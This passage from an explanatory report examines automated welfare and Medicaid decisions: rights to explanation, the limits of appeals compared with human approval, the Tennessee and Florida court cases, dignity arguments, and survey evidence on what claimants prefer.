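The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a technical description of every step would be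 enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

The company that produced the score said its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. An EU country that used Idaho's argument to keep its own formula secret would also have to show the formula to the regulator or a court.

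A benefit agency with a means test can meet this standard in a notice of a few lines. It might write: "Your employer reported pay of £1,000. We ignored the first £400 and took 55p off your benefit for each remaining pound, a total of £330. If your pay had been £900, we would have taken off £275." The claimant can check the pay against her payslip and redo the sum.

Britain's Universal Credit could produce such notices, since its program makes this kind of calculation. But CPAG's 2019 report *Computer Says "No!"* found that the online payment statements often gave an amount for housing or childcare without explaining how the department calculated it. Some claimants also didn't learn from the statements that they could appeal. CPAG collects its cases from welfare advisers, so the report can't show how often this happens, but every claimant receives the same type of statement.

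An explanation can be poor even when the formula behind the decision is simple. On 4 November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Florida had violated the rights of hundreds of thousands of people by sending them confusing letters when it ended their Medicaid. *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reports that sometimes even the state's own employees couldn't tell from a letter whose coverage was ending, or why. Before Florida cuts people off for earning too much, it must now tell them which income figures it used. *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reports that the state fixed the letters within months under the court order, after saying it couldn't. The case was about the letters, and the ruling would apply equally to a decision an official made by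 hand.

Even a clear explanation may not help someone show that a decision was wrong. In Stewart's example, a person learns that her risk score was 0.73, so she knows the reason for the decision but can't verify the score. Stewart proposes letting people run the program with altered facts to see whether the result changes, without needing to see the code. In Idaho, a family could have changed one answer about dressing and seen how many dollars depended on it. This would work well for disputes about a claimant's facts, but it wouldn't reveal whether the state had built the formula from bad records.

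### Whether an appeal can replace approval

Some supporters of automation argue that human approval before payment is unnecessary if claimants can appeal afterwards. They reason that approvers spend most of their time on correct awards, while an appeal involves a person only when somebody thinks there is a mistake.

A rough calculation supports part of this. Suppose a program makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 awards. Approvers who spend five minutes on each award need about 8,300 hours. If they correct 28 per cent of the mistakes, as the moderately careful officers did in the earlier example, they fix 280. Now suppose there are no approvers, a quarter of the 1,000 people with a wrong award appeal, and 60 per cent of them win. Appeals then fix 150 awards. If another 250 people appeal without good reason, and each appeal takes three hours, the 500 appeals take 1,500 hours. Appeals therefore fix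 about half as many mistakes as approvers in less than a fifth of the time. To fix as many, nearly half the people with a wrong award would have to appeal.

Which errors get corrected depends heavily on who appeals. People who are overpaid seldom do, so appeals leave in place overpayments that may later become debts. People who are underpaid may not know it. CPAG warns that some Universal Credit claimants don't realise the program has miscalculated their award, while others notice and have to contact the department every month because the same fault recurs. A claimant can therefore win each challenge without getting the program fixed.

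Others can't appeal without help. In Idaho, 859 people in the programme had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. A coordinator who helped people with appeals told the court that most of her clients couldn't read the notice, and that none could prepare a case alone. Preparing a case took hours of gathering documents and finding witnesses, and the hearing itself usually lasted two to four hours. The state paid nobody specifically to help with this. When lawyers asked how the state made sure that people without a family or advocate could appeal, a manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

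It also matters how long the appeal takes and what the claimant lives on meanwhile. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, because a person with no other income may be unable to live while she waits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It reasoned that these benefits don't depend on financial need and that the medical evidence is mostly written. At the time, hearings took more than a year. According to the dissenting opinion, George Eldridge's family lost their home and furniture after his payments stopped. Omega Young, the Indiana cancer patient who missed her renewal interview, won her appeal the day after she died.

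If the old payment continues until the hearing, an appeal works much like prior approval for the claimants who file one, because a person reviews the cut before it takes effect. This protects claimants far better than a later refund, but it costs the agency money and may leave those who lose with a debt. It also doesn't help new applicants, who have no earlier payment to continue.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to change the result. A British tribunal can replace the department's decision with any decision the department could lawfully have made. An Idaho hearing officer could uphold the official's decision or send it back, but could not change the budget. Before that hearing, two managers could raise a budget if a person's "health and safety" required it, but no law or regulation defined the phrase, and the managers gave no reasons when they refused. If the reviewer must accept the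 formula, an appeal can correct only mistakes in the answers the formula uses. This is probably the case in Australian aged care.

### Tennessee's Medicaid appeals

Tennessee offered appeals too, but a federal court found that its Medicaid programme, TennCare, had denied people a proper chance to contest its decisions. TennCare had introduced a computerised eligibility system in March 2019, and thousands of people said they had wrongly lost their health coverage. Thirty-five children and adults sued in 2020, in *A.M.C. v. Smith*.

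Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled for them in August 2024, after a five-day trial. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) begins by saying that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits they are entitled to. TennCare had ended people's coverage without checking whether they qualified on other grounds, according to the Network for Public Health Law. For example, a mother who earns too much to qualify as a parent may still qualify because of a disability. TennCare had also sent misleading notices or none at all, and had discriminated against disabled people.

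Software caused only some of the harm. *Federal court*, by the National Center for Law and Economic Justice, describes a family that went without coverage for three years because they hadn't answered paperwork that TennCare had mistakenly mailed to a horse pasture. An official who had to approve the termination would have seen only that the family hadn't replied. To catch the mistake, she would have had to phone them or check the address. The right to appeal was of little use to the family either, because people who don't receive the notice don't know there is a decision to appeal.

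The court stated that the software system's errors are TennCare's errors, a point that Grusin and Edwards (2024), whose organisation helped to bring the case, highlight in *Case Explainer*. But the court decided only that the state was liable. It sent the two sides to mediation, and would hold a hearing on remedies if that failed. In September 2024, Crenshaw (2024) clarified that the ruling was not yet final, so the period for filing an appeal had not started. Four years after the claimants sued, the court had not yet ordered TennCare to change its procedures.

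### The dignity argument

Some people would object to an automated decision even if it were accurate, well explained and easy to appeal. They argue that a government that can take away someone's income must treat her as a person, which requires someone who listens to her, can show mercy and answers to her for the result. Because a program can't do these things, they conclude that a person should decide. Reuben Steiger, a writer and entrepreneur, makes a popular version of this argument in The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, saying that a machine may recommend a decision but should never make it.

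The law professor Aziz Huq examined such arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found that none justifies a general right. People's decisions can also be biased, careless and hard to explain, and many official procedures never gave anyone much of a hearing. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning that the government must design and test the program properly. It is fair to compare programs with the officers an agency really has, because claimants have to deal with those officers. Some are curt or prejudiced, like the Dutch officials who treated small mistakes as fraud.

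Claimants have a real interest in being heard, but requiring an official to approve awards often does not serve it, because an official who clicks through awards on a screen never speaks to them. Steiger describes Robert Austin, who was living in a car in El Paso with his young daughter when Texas wrongly refused them benefits. Each time he called, he could not reach anyone who could explain the refusal. He needed somebody who would answer the phone, understand the case and be able to change the result. An agency could provide that without approving every award in advance. An interview also does little for claimants if what they say cannot affect the decision, as when an Australian assessor types a danger into a box that the algorithm ignores.

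Mercy requires a person with discretion. When the law fixes an amount, an officer can be no more merciful than a program. When the law does leave room, officers can use it unfairly, as some Dutch student grant officials did when they gave girls less. Requiring written reasons would limit this, but claimants who speak well or seem likeable would probably still get more mercy than others. A legislature could write a hardship exception into the rules so that everyone knows about it. The case for a human decision is strongest here, because someone would still have to judge what counts as hardship.

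The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer another reason to want a person to decide, which applies even if the person's decisions are no better than a program's. Writing mainly about courts, they argue in "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019) that people who judge others should be subject to judgment in turn. A benefits officer could lose her job and need to claim benefits herself, which a program never could. This may make her take decisions more seriously, but it protects claimants little if she can't imagine herself in their place. Lipsky's account of overloaded officials who sort people into familiar types suggests that many officers can't.

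Answerability is partly legal, and the Tennessee ruling shows that a court can hold an agency responsible for its software. But claimants usually want a person to explain the decision and to admit it if the agency was wrong. An approver may be poorly suited to this. If she followed a formula she didn't write and can't depart from, she can explain what it did but can't justify it.

Some claimants would also rather not have a person judge them. A man may find it easier to enter on a form that his wife has left, or that he is incontinent, than to tell an officer in a small town where they may meet again. For him, a compulsory human decision would be an extra indignity. This suggests giving people a right to ask for a person rather than making everyone see one. European data protection law does roughly this, and it also costs less. But, as with appeals, the people who most need this right may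 not know about it or may be afraid to use it.

### What claimants say they want

The best evidence on claimants' preferences comes from *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), which reports three studies of 3,249 people in Britain and the United States. In two of the studies, participants used a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program) to choose between a public servant and an "AI program" that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people. Some answered for themselves, and others predicted the other group's answers, with claimants predicting for non-claimants and vice versa.

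| | Participants | Share who were claimants | Usual wait with a public servant | Extra wrongful rejections accepted for a decision one week sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, representative sample | 987 | 20% | 8 weeks | 2.4 percentage points |
| UK, balanced sample | 1,462 | 48% | 4 weeks | 5 percentage points |

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide, by 5.9 points on the scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. The gap was not huge, but it went in the same direction for every combination of speed and accuracy. The British study also included a program that was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant. The average answer in that case was 45.4, so people still slightly preferred the human.

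In the third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of programs with no human option. Claimants and non-claimants gave fairly similar weight to accuracy, but claimants gave about half as much weight to speed. This fits poorly with the argument that automation serves people who can't wait long for money, since one would expect them to value speed most. Perhaps claimants have learned to plan around delays, or don't believe promises of faster service, but the study didn't test these explanations.

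The researchers also told some of the British participants that people wrongly rejected by the program could seek redress. Those participants believed it, but it made no significant difference to their willingness to let the program decide. Even an appeals process that works well may therefore not make automation more acceptable.

People who don't claim benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the program by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 in the UK, where they could earn money for accurate predictions. British claimants' predictions about non-claimants were close to correct. British non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew a claimant, did no better than other non-claimants. Ministers and programmers who guess what claimants would accept could easily make the same mistake, and so could an agency that surveys the general public, where claimants are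 a minority.

The studies don't establish how much people value human approval, because participants compared a program with a public servant and had no option in which an official approves the program's results. The scenarios also concerned AI that makes more mistakes than people do, while a well-tested program for means testing might make fewer. The first two studies took place in February and September 2022, according to *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), an earlier version of the paper. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and people's attitudes may have changed since then.

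In an experiment reported in "Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that ordinary people rated a hearing before a human judge as fairer than the same hearing before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a chance to speak and reached its decision in a way they could understand. If benefit claimants feel the same way, an agency could meet part of their objection to automated decisions by explaining its awards and listening to people who dispute them, though some would still want a person to decide.
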